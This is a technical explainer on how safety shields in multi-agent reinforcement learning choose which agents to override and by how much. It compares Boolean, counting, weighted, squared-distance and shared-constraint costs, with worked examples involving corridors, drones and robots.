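# Cost functions for safety shields in multi-agent reinforcement learning

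## What a shield does and where costs enter

A safety shield sits between a group of agents, such as delivery drones, cars or simulated robots, and their environment. At every time step it checks the actions the agents propose and, if those actions together would break a safety rule, replaces one or more of them before any take effect. Often several replacements would satisfy the rule, and they differ in which agents have to give way, how far and for how long. A cost function assigns a number to each replacement so that the shield can choose the one with the lowest cost.

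Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed shields in *Shield Synthesis* for hardware designs too complex to verify in full. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted the idea to a single learning agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Bharadwaj, Bloem and colleagues (2019) added costs in *Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems*, which they describe as the first work to build shields that meet a quantitative objective as well as a safety rule.

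### Several agents and one shield

In reinforcement learning a program learns by trial and error. It takes an action, the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward, and over many rounds the program adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. With several agents the usual model is a Markov game. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, write it as

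$$(N,\; S,\; \{A^i\}_{i\in N},\; P,\; \{R^i\}_{i\in N},\; \gamma).$$

Here $N$ is the set of agents, $S$ the set of states and $A^i$ the set of actions available to agent $i$. At step $t$ every agent picks an action, and together these form the joint action $a_t = (a_t^1,\dots,a_t^n)$. The environment moves from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, and agent $i$ receives reward $R^i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards. Each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and so does safety. For example, a robot can safely enter an empty cell unless another robot enters it at the same time.

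Giving agents a large negative reward for each collision may not be enough to prevent collisions. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested this approach on four small grid maps with two agents each. Increasing the penalty did not reliably bring collisions to zero, and on two of the maps, agents that learned independently stopped heading for their targets. CQ-learning, a more sophisticated algorithm in which agents take account of each other only where conflicts arise, still averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions in the evaluation runs. With a shield, there were no collisions on any of the four maps, and the agents also earned more reward on three of them. These are toy problems, but the failure of penalties alone is a common complaint in the field. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may still choose a collision with a reward of −100 if it expects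 to earn more elsewhere.

The shield sits between the agents and the environment. It receives the state $s_t$ and the agents' joint action $a_t$, and passes the action on unchanged if it is safe. Otherwise, the shield replaces it with a safe joint action $\bar a_t$, to which the environment responds. The shield overrides each agent $k$ for which $\bar a_t^k \neq a_t^k$. Authors also call an override an "interference", "intervention" or "correction". A shield that handles all the agents at once is called a central shield.

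An agent's controller is whatever proposes its actions, and may be a learned policy, a planning program or a person. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' warehouse case study, the drones' tasks can come from a human operator or an automated system. The shield treats both the same way because it needs only the proposed actions.

### Before the choice or after it

In their review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues distinguish two places for a shield. A pre-shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a software package in which the learning algorithm receives this list at every training step as a mask, a row of true-or-false values over the possible actions. A post-shield lets the controller choose freely, then replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues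 call these preemptive and post-posed shielding.

Pre-shielding requires a learning algorithm that accepts a mask, and several popular algorithms have versions that do. Post-shielding works with almost anything, including trained policies and controllers that were not designed for a shield. But overwriting actions can slow a learner's exploration and obscure the link between an action and its reward.

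Interference costs apply mainly to post-shields, because a post-shield has to choose a replacement action, whereas under pre-shielding the controller makes the final choice. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, separates methods that substitute some safe action from methods that project the proposed action onto the closest safe one. Projection implies a measure of how bad each change would be.

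### Computing the shield

A shield has to look ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. No action can save the car once it reaches the edge, so the shield must brake long before anything has visibly gone wrong. The computation that finds the last safe moment has three components.

The safety rule is written as an automaton, a machine with finitely many states. A safety rule requires that something bad never happen, and any breach shows up after finitely many steps. The automaton reads observations and actions step by step and enters an error state as soon as they break the rule. Its states serve as memory. For a rule such as "once open, the valve stays open for three seconds", they record how long ago the valve opened.

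Another is a coarse model of the environment, also an automaton, that leaves out details irrelevant to safety. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues model two robots in a corridor using only the distance between the robots.

These two automata define a two-player game. The environment player picks the next observation from those the model allows, and the system player answers with a joint action. The system player wins if play never reaches an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the system player can win whatever the environment player does. An algorithm finds this region by working backwards. It starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment player can force play into the set at the next step, until no further state qualifies. The states left outside the set form the winning region.

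Alshiekh and colleagues' paper gives the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres. The inflow can reach 2 litres a second, the outflow can drop to zero, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. This limit follows from three seconds at full inflow with no outflow, and nobody wrote it into the rule.

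In symbols, let the environment model have states $Q^e$ and let the rule automaton have states $Q^s$, of which $F^s$ are the non-error states. The game has states $G = Q^e \times Q^s$ and safe states $F = Q^e \times F^s$. Write $L$ for the set of observations, $A$ for the set of joint actions and $\delta(g,l,a)$ for the state that follows $g$ after observation $l$ and joint action $a$. Then set $W_0 = F$ and

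$$W_{k+1} = \{\, g \in W_k \;:\; \text{for every } l \in L \text{ there is an } a \in A \text{ with } \delta(g,l,a) \in W_k \,\}.$$

The sets can only shrink, and since $G$ is finite they stop shrinking at some point. The set at which they stop is the winning region $W$. A post-shield in state $g$ that receives observation $l$ and proposed joint action $a$ outputs

$$\lambda(g,(l,a)) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \delta(g,l,a) \in W,\\ \bar a & \text{otherwise, for some } \bar a \text{ with } \delta(g,l,\bar a) \in W. \end{cases}$$

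Könighofer and colleagues note that the backward search takes time linear in the size of the game graph. However, the graph grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions and four have 625, and the number of joint states grows in the same way. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps.

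The guarantee also depends on the model being accurate. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the system player wins any play in which the environment departs from its model, so the shield guarantees nothing from then on. For cases where a worst-case model would forbid every action, Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that accept an action if the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps stays below a threshold. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that designers seldom know the probabilities needed to compute such a shield. The paper instead computes the shield for a set of possible probabilities and guards against the worst of them.

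### Two requirements, and the choice they leave open

Bharadwaj and colleagues state two requirements that a shield $S$ must meet for a safety rule $\varphi$. *Correctness* means that for every multi-agent system $D$, the combination of $D$ and $S$ satisfies $\varphi$. *No unnecessary interference* means that the shield's output equals the system's output as long as the system's outputs are not wrong. An output is wrong if it leads out of the winning region, so that nothing can guarantee safety any longer.

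Bloem and colleagues discuss a controller for the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads must never have green at the same time. A shield that always shows red on both roads is trivially correct, but the ban on unnecessary overrides excludes it. When the controller proposes green for both, the shield may change this to green for the highway only, green for the farm road only, or red for both. Correctness and the ban on unnecessary overrides don't determine which of the three it should choose. Alshiekh and colleagues state that their own construction substitutes an "arbitrary but fixed" safe action.

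With one agent an arbitrary replacement may be tolerable. With several, it decides who gives way. Take a corridor of six cells, in which each robot can move left, move right or stay. A blue robot stands in cell 2 and an orange robot in cell 4, and both propose to move into cell 3. There are nine joint actions, and only the proposed one causes a collision. (None of the others leads into a trap, because two robots in different cells can always stay where they are.) The shield thus has eight safe replacements:

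| What the shield changes | Safe joint actions (blue, orange) |
|---|---|
| Blue only | (stay, left), (left, left) |
| Orange only | (right, stay), (right, right) |
| Both | (stay, stay), (stay, right), (left, stay), (left, right) |

A shield that always outputs (stay, stay) meets both requirements, but the two robots may then face each other across an empty cell indefinitely. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore tighten the second requirement so that the shield must change as few agents' actions as possible. This rules out the bottom row, but it does not determine whether blue or orange should stop, or whether the robot that gives way should wait or back off.

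Asking the controllers for more information does not always resolve a conflict between robots. Alshiekh and colleagues let a single agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. If both robots rank "enter cell 3" first and "stay" second, the shield still cannot tell from the lists which robot should get its second choice.

A central pre-shield avoids the problem because its version of the second requirement leaves no choice. In *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020), which treats systems with real-time clocks, a post-shield must not deviate unnecessarily, whereas a pre-shield must offer *all* safe outputs, and there is only one such list. Choice returns when each agent has a separate list. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents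 each pick 0 or 1, only (1,1) is unsafe, and the team earns most from (1,0). A central shield can allow all three safe pairs. If each agent's list may contain only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does, both lists contain only 0, which rules out (1,0). Allowing one agent to pick 1 again requires restricting the other to 0, so someone has to decide which agent to restrict.

### Three things called cost

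Papers on safe reinforcement learning use "cost" for three different quantities. One system can contain all three, so it helps to distinguish them by what each one measures.

The safety cost is used to limit how much unsafe behaviour a policy may accumulate. It comes from constrained reinforcement learning, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) review for single agents and for groups in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. The learner receives a cost signal alongside the reward and must keep the expected total cost $J_C(\pi)$ of its policy $\pi$ within a budget, $J_C(\pi) \le d$. Multi-agent versions assign costs either to each agent or to the group. In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) and the benchmark suite *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), each agent has its own cost functions and limits, and its costs depend on the state and its own action.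 In *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a single non-negative cost depends on the joint action, and all agents share one budget per episode. In both cases, a budget above zero permits some harm, whereas a shield with an absolute guarantee permits none. For example, if each collision has a cost of 1 and the budget is 2, a policy that collides twice in every episode is acceptable.

The learner penalty is a separate quantity, which a learning algorithm records against a proposal that the shield overrode. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues give each overridden agent a fixed negative number. In their corridor example, the shield turns (stay, left) into (stay, stay) and the orange agent receives −1. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider giving no penalty and crediting the rejected proposal with whatever reward the replacement earned. The penalty is applied after the shield has decided, so it does not affect that decision,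 and it has no effect if the controllers do not learn.

The corridor example left open which safe replacement the shield should output. The designer settles this with an interference cost, a number assigned to each way of changing the proposed joint action. Bharadwaj and colleagues build their shields to keep this cost low. In one of their experiments, two agents share a charging station, and overriding agent 1 has a higher cost than overriding agent 2. In the run they illustrate, the shield overrides agent 2 when the agents are about to collide at the station. The cost applies whether or not the agents are learning. It ranks only joint actions that stay inside the winning region, so a badly chosen cost may delay the wrong drone but cannot cause a crash that the model would have ruled out.

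## Pricing which agents are overridden

Bharadwaj and colleagues define an interference cost as a function $c$ of two joint actions, the one the controllers proposed and the one the shield puts out. Its value is a natural number:

$$c(a,\bar a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar a = a,\\ f(a,\bar a) > 0 & \text{if } \bar a \neq a. \end{cases}$$

The system's designer chooses $f$, and a higher value marks a less desirable override. The definition leaves the designer a lot of freedom, so changing "right" to "stay" may have a higher cost than the reverse. The restriction to natural numbers is a minor limitation, because a designer who prefers fractions can multiply them all by the same factor to get whole numbers without changing the ranking. The requirement that every override have a positive cost matters more, because it means that no agent can have a cost of zero and that passing on a safe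 proposal is always the lowest-cost output at that step.

The cost depends only on the two joint actions, not on the state. A designer who wants to assign a higher cost to stopping a drone when its battery is low would have to extend the definition.

### Boolean and counting costs

Bharadwaj and colleagues name two concrete cost functions. The Boolean cost treats the whole group as a single system and charges 1 for any override:

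$$c_B(a,\bar a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar a = a,\\ 1 & \text{if } \bar a \neq a. \end{cases}$$

In the corridor example, where the blue and orange robots both propose to enter cell 3, all eight safe replacements have a Boolean cost of 1. A shield that minimises this cost may therefore stop both robots when stopping one would be enough.

The Boolean cost, which is 1 when the shield changes the controller's output and 0 otherwise, is more useful when there is only one controller to override and the question is how often to override it. In the conference talk *Shield Synthesis for AI*, Könighofer (2019) uses it for a shield that corrects a learned traffic-light controller and also tries to keep the longest queue short. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) gives the same cost as a simple example for shields that each correct the controller of a single junction.

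The counting cost is the number of agents whose actions the shield changes:

$$c_\#(a,\bar a) = |\{\,p : \bar a^p \neq a^p\,\}|.$$

This cost is the number of agents whose actions the shield changes. In the corridor, it is 1 for the four replacements that change one robot's action and 2 for the four that change both. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues require a shield to change as few agents' actions as possible, which amounts to minimising this cost at every step.

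The counting cost does not depend on which agent caused the conflict. Suppose the two robots stand in neighbouring cells, with blue on the left. Blue proposes to stay, and orange proposes to move left into blue's cell. Telling orange to stay costs 1. If the cell to blue's left is free, telling blue to move left also prevents the collision and also costs 1, although blue had not proposed to move. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' shield stops orange in this situation, but the counting cost alone would allow either correction.

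### Agent weights

A designer can break such ties by giving each agent $p$ a positive weight $w_p$ and adding up the weights of the agents that the shield overrides:

$$c_w(a,\bar a) = \sum_{p\,:\,\bar a^p \neq a^p} w_p.$$

If every weight is 1, this sum is the counting cost. Bharadwaj and colleagues say that different agents can have different costs to express a preference between them, but they do not write out the sum. In her talk, Könighofer also lists the counting cost and agent-specific costs separately. With a weight of 2 for blue and 1 for orange, the shield in the corridor makes orange give way. Orange may still wait or back off, since both replacements change only orange's action.

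Bharadwaj and colleagues use unequal costs in both of their experiments. In their warehouse simulation, three drones work among two rows of shelves, and each drone chooses from 17 precomputed trajectories. Overriding the orange drone has a higher cost than overriding either of the others, so that the shield avoids overriding it where possible.

The shield can still override an agent whose override cost is high. In the charging-station experiment, it at first holds back only agent 2, which has the lower override cost. One step later it overrides both agents, moving agent 1 off the station and making agent 2 wait because the safety rule forbids one agent to enter in the step after the other has left. The paper gives no reason for moving agent 1. A plausible reason is that leaving it in place would have meant holding agent 2 back for longer, and the shield minimises costs added over time.

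Corbin, Li and Rogers (2026), in *Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences*, also add up a separate term for each agent, but in a setting where agents can divide a correction between them. Each agent $i$ receives a share $x_i$ of a resource called avoidance credit, and the shares add up to 1. An agent with more credit has to contribute less to the correction. If the group needs a total correction of size $S$, agent $i$ contributes

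$$\Delta_i = \frac{(1-x_i)\,S}{\sum_j (1-x_j)}.$$

If two agents hold credits of 0.7 and 0.3, the first contributes 30% of the correction and the second 70%. Each agent's valuation $v_i(x_i)$ rises with its credit $x_i$, but by less and less, and the method splits the credit to maximise $\sum_i v_i(x_i)$. The agents keep their valuations private and bid for credit in an auction. A fixed weight per agent leads to an all-or-nothing choice of which agents are corrected. Valuations that flatten out tend to favour sharing the correction, because each agent values its first bit of relief most.

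### Minimal correcting sets

When a joint action is unsafe, some groups of agents can restore safety by changing their actions and others cannot. Write $D(a,\bar a)$ for the set of agents that a replacement $\bar a$ overrides. Bharadwaj and colleagues call a set of agents $\Pi$ a minimal correcting set for an unsafe proposal $a$ if two conditions hold:

- some safe replacement $\bar a$ has $D(a,\bar a) = \Pi$;
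- no safe replacement $\bar a$ has a $D(a,\bar a)$ that is strictly smaller than $\Pi$ and contained in it.

They introduce the notion to define fair shields. The corridor example has two minimal correcting sets, {blue} and {orange}. The set containing both robots is not minimal, because changing one of them is enough.

Minimal correcting sets can differ in size. Suppose three drones must keep a minimum distance from one another. Drone A is flying between B and C and is about to come too close to both, while B and C are far enough apart. The shield can restore safety by moving A alone or by moving B and C together. Moving only B or only C is not enough, because A would still come too close to the other. The minimal correcting sets are therefore {A} and {B, C}. The table lists the cost of every set of drones that the shield could override to restore safety.

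| Drones overridden | Boolean cost | Counting cost | Weights 5, 2, 2 for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| A and B | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| A and C | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 3 | 9 |

All rows have the same Boolean cost, so the shield can choose any of them. Under the counting cost, it overrides A. With weights of 5 for A and 2 each for B and C, it overrides B and C instead, because their combined weight is only 4. If the weights of B and C stay fixed, the shield overrides A when A's weight is below 4 and overrides B and C when it is above 4. At exactly 4, the two options tie.

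The shield adds these weights together rather than using them only to rank the drones. If a third drone of weight 2 were also too close to A, moving the other three would cost 6, and the shield would move A instead. To make A the last resort in every conflict, the designer has to give it a weight larger than the combined weight of all the other drones.

With positive weights, the lowest-cost safe replacement at a single step overrides a minimal correcting set. Otherwise, another safe replacement would override only some of the same agents and cost less. A designer can also make any minimal correcting set $\Pi$ the lowest-cost choice by giving each agent in $\Pi$ a weight of 1 and every other agent a weight greater than the number of agents in $\Pi$. Any other correcting set includes at least one agent outside $\Pi$, whose weight alone exceeds the cost of overriding all of $\Pi$. But the same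 weights apply to every conflict, so weights that suit one conflict may be wrong for another.

Choosing which agents to override resembles a problem in logic. *Exact and approximate determination of the Pareto set using minimal correction subsets* (2022) considers formulas with hard clauses, which must hold, and soft clauses, which may fail. A correction subset is a set of soft clauses whose removal makes the rest satisfiable, and it is minimal if no proper subset does the same. The best solution removes the smallest correction subset or, in a weighted version, the one with the lowest total weight. A shield's choice at one step has this form if the hard clauses encode the safety rule and each soft clause encodes one agent taking its proposed action.

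### What a sum over agents cannot express

A weighted sum adds the same cost for overriding an agent regardless of which others are overridden, which is sometimes wrong. Suppose drones B and C film a site, where one working camera is enough, and drones A and D deliver parcels. When a camera drone and a delivery drone get in each other's way, the designer usually wants the camera drone to stop. But if this happens to B and A at the same moment as C and D, stopping both camera drones would leave the site unwatched, so the designer would rather stop one camera drone and one delivery drone.

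No choice of weights produces this behaviour. C stops for D in an ordinary meeting only if $w_C < w_D$. In the double conflict, stopping B and D has a lower total weight than stopping B and C only if $w_B + w_D < w_B + w_C$, which requires $w_D < w_C$. The same contradiction arises between A and B if the designer prefers to stop A and C.

Permissions have a similar limit. In Adalat and colleagues' example, separate lists for the two agents could not exclude only the pair (1,1), because separate lists always allow every combination of their entries.

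The definition of interference cost permits any positive $f$, so the designer can replace the sum with a table that has one entry for each set of agents. For example, the table could assign a cost of 2 to stopping B or C alone, 3 to stopping A or D alone, 20 to stopping B and C together, and the ordinary sum to every other set. In the double conflict, stopping B and C costs 20, while stopping B and D, or A and C, costs 5. When C meets D alone, C still stops, because 2 is less than 3. The shield will still stop both camera drones if the only safe replacements stop both.

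Such a table grows quickly. It has $2^n - 1$ entries for $n$ agents, or 1,023 for ten agents, where a weighted sum needs ten numbers. A table that also distinguishes between actions is far larger. The three warehouse drones have $17^3 = 4{,}913$ joint actions, which makes about 24 million pairs of proposed and corrected joint actions. A compromise is to keep the weights and add a surcharge $s_{pq}$ for particular pairs:

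$$c(a,\bar a) = \sum_p w_p x_p + \sum_{p<q} s_{pq}\, x_p x_q,$$

where $x_p$ is 1 if the shield overrides agent $p$ and 0 otherwise. For ten agents this takes at most 55 numbers. In the camera example a single surcharge of 16 for B and C is enough.

A surcharge can also be negative. If two robots carry a beam together, stopping one also stops the other, so a designer might set the cost at 4 for overriding either robot alone and 4 for overriding both. But if overriding both cost only 3, the shield would override the second robot even when changing the first robot's action was enough. The ban on unnecessary interference would not prevent this, because it restricts when a shield may act, not how many agents it may override. The lowest-cost replacement is certain to override a minimal correcting set only if adding an agent to the set always raises the cost.

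### Comparing shields without numbers

Researchers can also compare shields without assigning costs, by looking at where the shields intervene. The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) defines a shield's interference set as the set of situations in which the shield would change an action that the controller might propose. A situation is a history of observations and actions together with the current observation. A correct shield is minimally correct if, for every controller, its interference set is contained in that of every other correct shield.

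The thesis points out two drawbacks of this definition, one of which is that it treats all overrides as equally important. A shield that moves drone A and a shield that moves drones B and C intervene in the same situation, so they have the same interference set and the definition cannot distinguish them. Numerical costs can distinguish them because one override costs 5 and the other 4.

Cano Córdoba uses numerical costs for this reason in a later chapter, on shields that keep a classifier's decisions balanced between groups of people. For each person $i$, the classifier makes a recommendation $r_i$ to accept or reject them and attaches a cost $c_i$ to reversing it. The shield incurs $c_i$ whenever the final decision $y_i$ differs from $r_i$. In the thesis's running example, a company is hiring a customer service team in a country with two official languages, and the numbers of speakers of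 each may differ by at most 20% of the team's size. The cost of a reversal is high for clearly strong or clearly weak candidates and low for borderline ones. The cost of an override thus varies from case to case, which is not possible with Bharadwaj and colleagues' function of two joint actions.

The other drawback is that a minimally correct shield may not exist. Suppose a controller can output only $a$ or $b$, and a rule requires $a$ at least once. If the controller always outputs $b$, a correct shield has to replace $b$ with $a$ at some step $k$. But that shield would also override a controller that outputs $b$ through step $k$ and $a$ from then on, which would have satisfied the rule by itself. A shield that intervenes later would not override that controller, but it would override another that would have output $a$ one step after the intervention.

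This difficulty does not arise for safety rules. The rule in the example is not one, because no finite run of $b$s breaks it. Cano Córdoba proves that a minimally correct shield exists whenever the system player can win the safety game. For a post-shield, any winning strategy can supply the replacement actions, so the theorem determines when the shield should intervene but not which agents it should override.

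## Pricing how far an action is changed

A cost based on the number of overrides is the same for small and large corrections. If a drone proposes to fly at 10 m/s, slowing it to 9 m/s and stopping it each count as one override, so the shield may stop a drone that only needed to slow down. A designer can avoid this by making the cost depend on the size of the change, measured as either the distance between the proposed action and its replacement or the value the agent loses by taking the replacement.

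### Distance between actions

Distance suits actions that are numbers, such as accelerations. (It is less clear how far "stay" is from "left".) With agent weights $w_p$ as before, the weighted squared cost is

$$c_2(a,\bar a) = \sum_p w_p\,\lVert \bar a^p - a^p\rVert^2.$$

Control engineers minimise costs of this kind in safety filters built on control barrier functions. A barrier function $h$ gives each state a safety margin, which is negative if the state is unsafe. The filter lets the margin shrink, but only at a rate that falls to zero as the margin does. In symbols, $dh/dt \ge -\kappa(h)$ for some increasing function $\kappa$ with $\kappa(0)=0$. For many vehicles the actions enter $dh/dt$ linearly, and the condition becomes

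$$\sum_p g_p(s)\cdot \bar a^p + b(s) \ge 0.$$

Here $g_p$ measures how strongly agent $p$'s action affects the margin, and $b$ contains the terms that do not depend on the actions. Minimising a squared cost under linear constraints is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly enough to repeat at every control step.

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, apply this to teams of mobile robots. Their margin compares two robots' closing speed with the highest speed from which they could still brake in time. If the robots are a distance $d$ apart, must stay at least $D$ apart and have acceleration limits $m_i$ and $m_j$, their closing speed may not exceed $\sqrt{2(m_i+m_j)(d-D)}$. For example, two robots with limits of 2.0 and 0.5 m/s² that are 0.2 m farther apart than the minimum may close at up to 1 m/s. Each pair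 of robots has its own constraint, and a central filter picks the accelerations that satisfy all of them with the smallest unweighted sum of squared changes.

*Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung, 2024) adds a weight for each agent. The paper describes an agent with a larger weight as less responsible for safety, because the filter changes its action less.

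The choice between squared and absolute changes affects how the agents divide a correction. Suppose two robots are driving towards each other and must slow down by a total of 3 m/s. Robot 1 has weight 1 and robot 2 has weight 2. If they slow down by $d_1$ and $d_2$, the squared cost is $d_1^2 + 2d_2^2$, with $d_2 = 3 - d_1$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $2d_1 = 4(3-d_1)$, so robot 1 slows by 2 m/s and robot 2 by 1 m/s. The cost is 6, compared with 6.75 for an equal split and 9 if robot 1 does everything.

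With absolute changes, the cost is $d_1 + 2d_2$. It is 4 for the same split and 3 if robot 1 makes the whole correction, so robot 1 makes all of it. Each further m/s from robot 1 adds 1 to the cost, however much it has already slowed, while each m/s from robot 2 adds 2. Under squared costs, the first m/s from either robot adds little and later ones add more, so sharing the correction lowers the total cost.

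The table adds the weighted count from the previous section, and a case in which robot 1 can slow by at most 2.5 m/s.

| Cost | Slowing of robots 1 and 2, no limit | Robot 1 limited to 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Weight per override | 3 or more, and 0 | 0, and 3 or more |
| Weight × absolute change | 3 and 0 | 2.5 and 0.5 |
| Weight × squared change | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |

Under the weighted count, the limit shifts the entire correction to robot 2, because robot 1 can no longer restore safety alone and overriding both robots would cost 3, compared with 2 for overriding only robot 2. The count also puts no upper bound on how much the overridden robot slows down.

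Absolute costs are sensitive to small differences in weight. With weights of 1 and 1.01, robot 1 still makes the whole correction, and if the weights swap, robot 2 does. Squared costs split the correction almost evenly in both cases. If the weights vary with the situation, a robot under absolute costs could receive the full correction at one step and none at the next.

A drawback of squared costs is that the filter changes the action of every agent that can help, because the first small change to each action adds almost nothing to the total. If ten robots with equal weights could each make the whole correction, the squared cost is lowest when each makes a tenth of it. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues require the shield to change as few agents' actions as possible, which would allow only one override in this case. A designer who wants to limit both the size of the changes and the number of agents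 overridden can add a fixed cost per override to the squared cost. The problem is then no longer a plain quadratic program, because the optimiser also has to choose which agents to override.

The split depends on geometry as well as on the weights. If a joint proposal falls short of a single constraint by $S$ and no agent reaches its limits, the lowest-cost correction is

$$\bar a^p - a^p = S\,\frac{g_p/w_p}{\sum_q \lVert g_q\rVert^2/w_q}.$$

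Suppose robot 2 drives straight at robot 1, while robot 1 drives at 60° to the line between them. Slowing robot 1 by 1 m/s reduces the closing speed by only 0.5 m/s. If the closing speed has to fall by 3 m/s and the filter may only slow the robots down, each robot slows by 2 m/s under the formula, because robot 2's larger weight cancels out its larger effect on the closing speed.

The units matter too. A vehicle's action may combine an acceleration in m/s² with a steering rate in radians per second, and a squared distance adds the two as if they were comparable. Switching from radians to degrees would multiply the steering term by about 3,283, so the filter would brake in many situations where it used to steer. The designer therefore needs a scale for each action component as well as a weight for each agent.

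### Weights learned from drivers

Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung use the weighted filter to describe how people give way to each other. They assume that each driver has a desired control, such as holding speed, and that the filter turns these into what the drivers do. They then search for weights that add up to 1 and make the filter's output match the recorded behaviour. In tests on artificial data for two and six agents, the search recovered the weights used to generate the data.

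They also trained a small neural network on recordings of pairs of people swapping lanes in a driving simulator. The network computes the weights from the cars' relative position and speed. When the car behind was faster and overtook, the network gave it the larger weight, consistent with the slower driver yielding in the recordings. When the cars started side by side at equal speed, either driver might yield. The network then gave both cars the same weight in every situation, so the weights didn't reflect that one driver had yielded in each encounter.

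In *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (Remy, Chang and Leung, 2026), a model produces a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set, so it can represent both outcomes. The paper also extends the filter to constraints between all pairs of agents at once. The data are five minutes of traffic at one real intersection. Drivers' true weights can't be observed, so the authors tested the model by predicting the cars' positions over the next second. The average error was between 0.18 and 0.22 m for five versions of the model, compared with 0.41 m for the desired controls alone and 0.14 m for a model that predicted the controls directly, without weights. Two of the five versions learned to assign the same weight to every car in every scene and still had the lowest average errors of the five. Most cars in the data drove at nearly constant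 speed, so a low error is weak evidence that the weights are meaningful.

A shield would need a stricter version of this filter. Remy and colleagues let it violate the safety constraint with a penalty, because they are analysing behaviour and not guaranteeing safety. They also add a small penalty on the size of the control, $\beta\lVert \bar a^p\rVert^2$, so that the solution stays unique when an agent's weight is zero. With their value of $\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 0.5, the filter scales even safe proposals down to $0.5/0.6$, or 83%, of their size. In a shield, that would break the ban on unnecessary interference.

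Learned weights also reproduce the habits in the data. In the lane-swap recordings, other drivers usually yielded to those who approached from behind at higher speed, so a shield with these weights would favour the faster car. A designer may want that for smooth merging, or may think it rewards pushy driving.

### Shares of a constraint

Weights require one filter that sees all the agents. To let each robot run its own filter, designers split the constraint itself. Robot $p$ receives a share $\theta_p \ge 0$, the shares add up to 1, and each robot must satisfy

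$$\theta_p\, b(s) + g_p(s)\cdot \bar a^p \ge 0.$$

These conditions add up to the joint constraint. If $b$ is negative, the robots have to act to stay safe, and a robot with a larger share makes more of the correction. A larger share gives a robot more freedom if $b$ is positive.

Wang and colleagues base the shares on the robots' acceleration limits. In one of their three versions, robot $i$ receives $m_i/(m_i+m_j)$ of its constraint with robot $j$, where $m_i$ is robot $i$'s acceleration limit. Their experiment used three small Khepera robots, each limited to 2.0 m/s², and one larger Magellan robot limited to 0.5 m/s². Under this formula, a Khepera would receive 80% of its constraint with the Magellan. If the two had to brake by a combined 2.5 m/s², each would brake at its limit. An equal split would require 1.25 m/s² from the Magellan, which is more than it can deliver. The experiment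 used a related rule that splits some terms by acceleration limit, and the small robots swerved while the large one kept going.

Shares based on ability don't reflect whose task is more urgent. Wang and colleagues set priority with a separate parameter that controls how quickly a robot may use up its safety margin. In their simulation of two robots with conflicting goals, the one with the larger parameter drove straight on and the other went around it. They also prove that robots with different parameters remain safe together.

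Splitting a constraint between agents can cause overrides that a central filter would avoid. Suppose two robots must brake at a total of at least 3 m/s², split equally, so each must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more. If robot 1 proposes to brake at 3 m/s² and robot 2 proposes not to brake, the joint action is safe. But robot 2's filter still makes robot 2 brake at 1.5 m/s², because it enforces that robot's share whatever robot 1 does.

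A robot with several neighbours may also be unable to meet all its shares at once. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, show that any non-negative shares adding up to 1 preserve the safety condition, provided every robot can meet its own. They therefore recompute the shares at every step to make the tightest robot's margin as large as possible. If each robot's possible actions form a polygon or a similar flat-sided set, this is a linear program:

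$$\max\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad t \le \theta_{k,p}\,b_k + g_{k,p}\cdot \bar a^p \;\text{ for every constraint } k \text{ and robot } p \text{ in it}.$$

The shares of each constraint must still add up to 1. If the best $t$ is zero or more, every robot can meet its shares, and of the actions that meet them, each robot picks the one closest to its own proposal. If the best $t$ is negative, no way of dividing the constraints lets every robot meet its shares, so the robots apply the actions that keep the worst margin as high as possible.

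Sah and Keshavan simulated teams of 6 to 12 vehicles that could accelerate only along their heading. In 160 runs with mixed acceleration limits, at least one vehicle could not meet its shares at 51% of control steps under equal shares, 49% under shares based on capability and 6.2% under the optimised shares. Vehicles came closer than the safety distance in 118, 121 and 24 of the runs respectively. Shares based on capability did hardly better than equal shares, perhaps because they ignore how many neighbours a vehicle must avoid at once.

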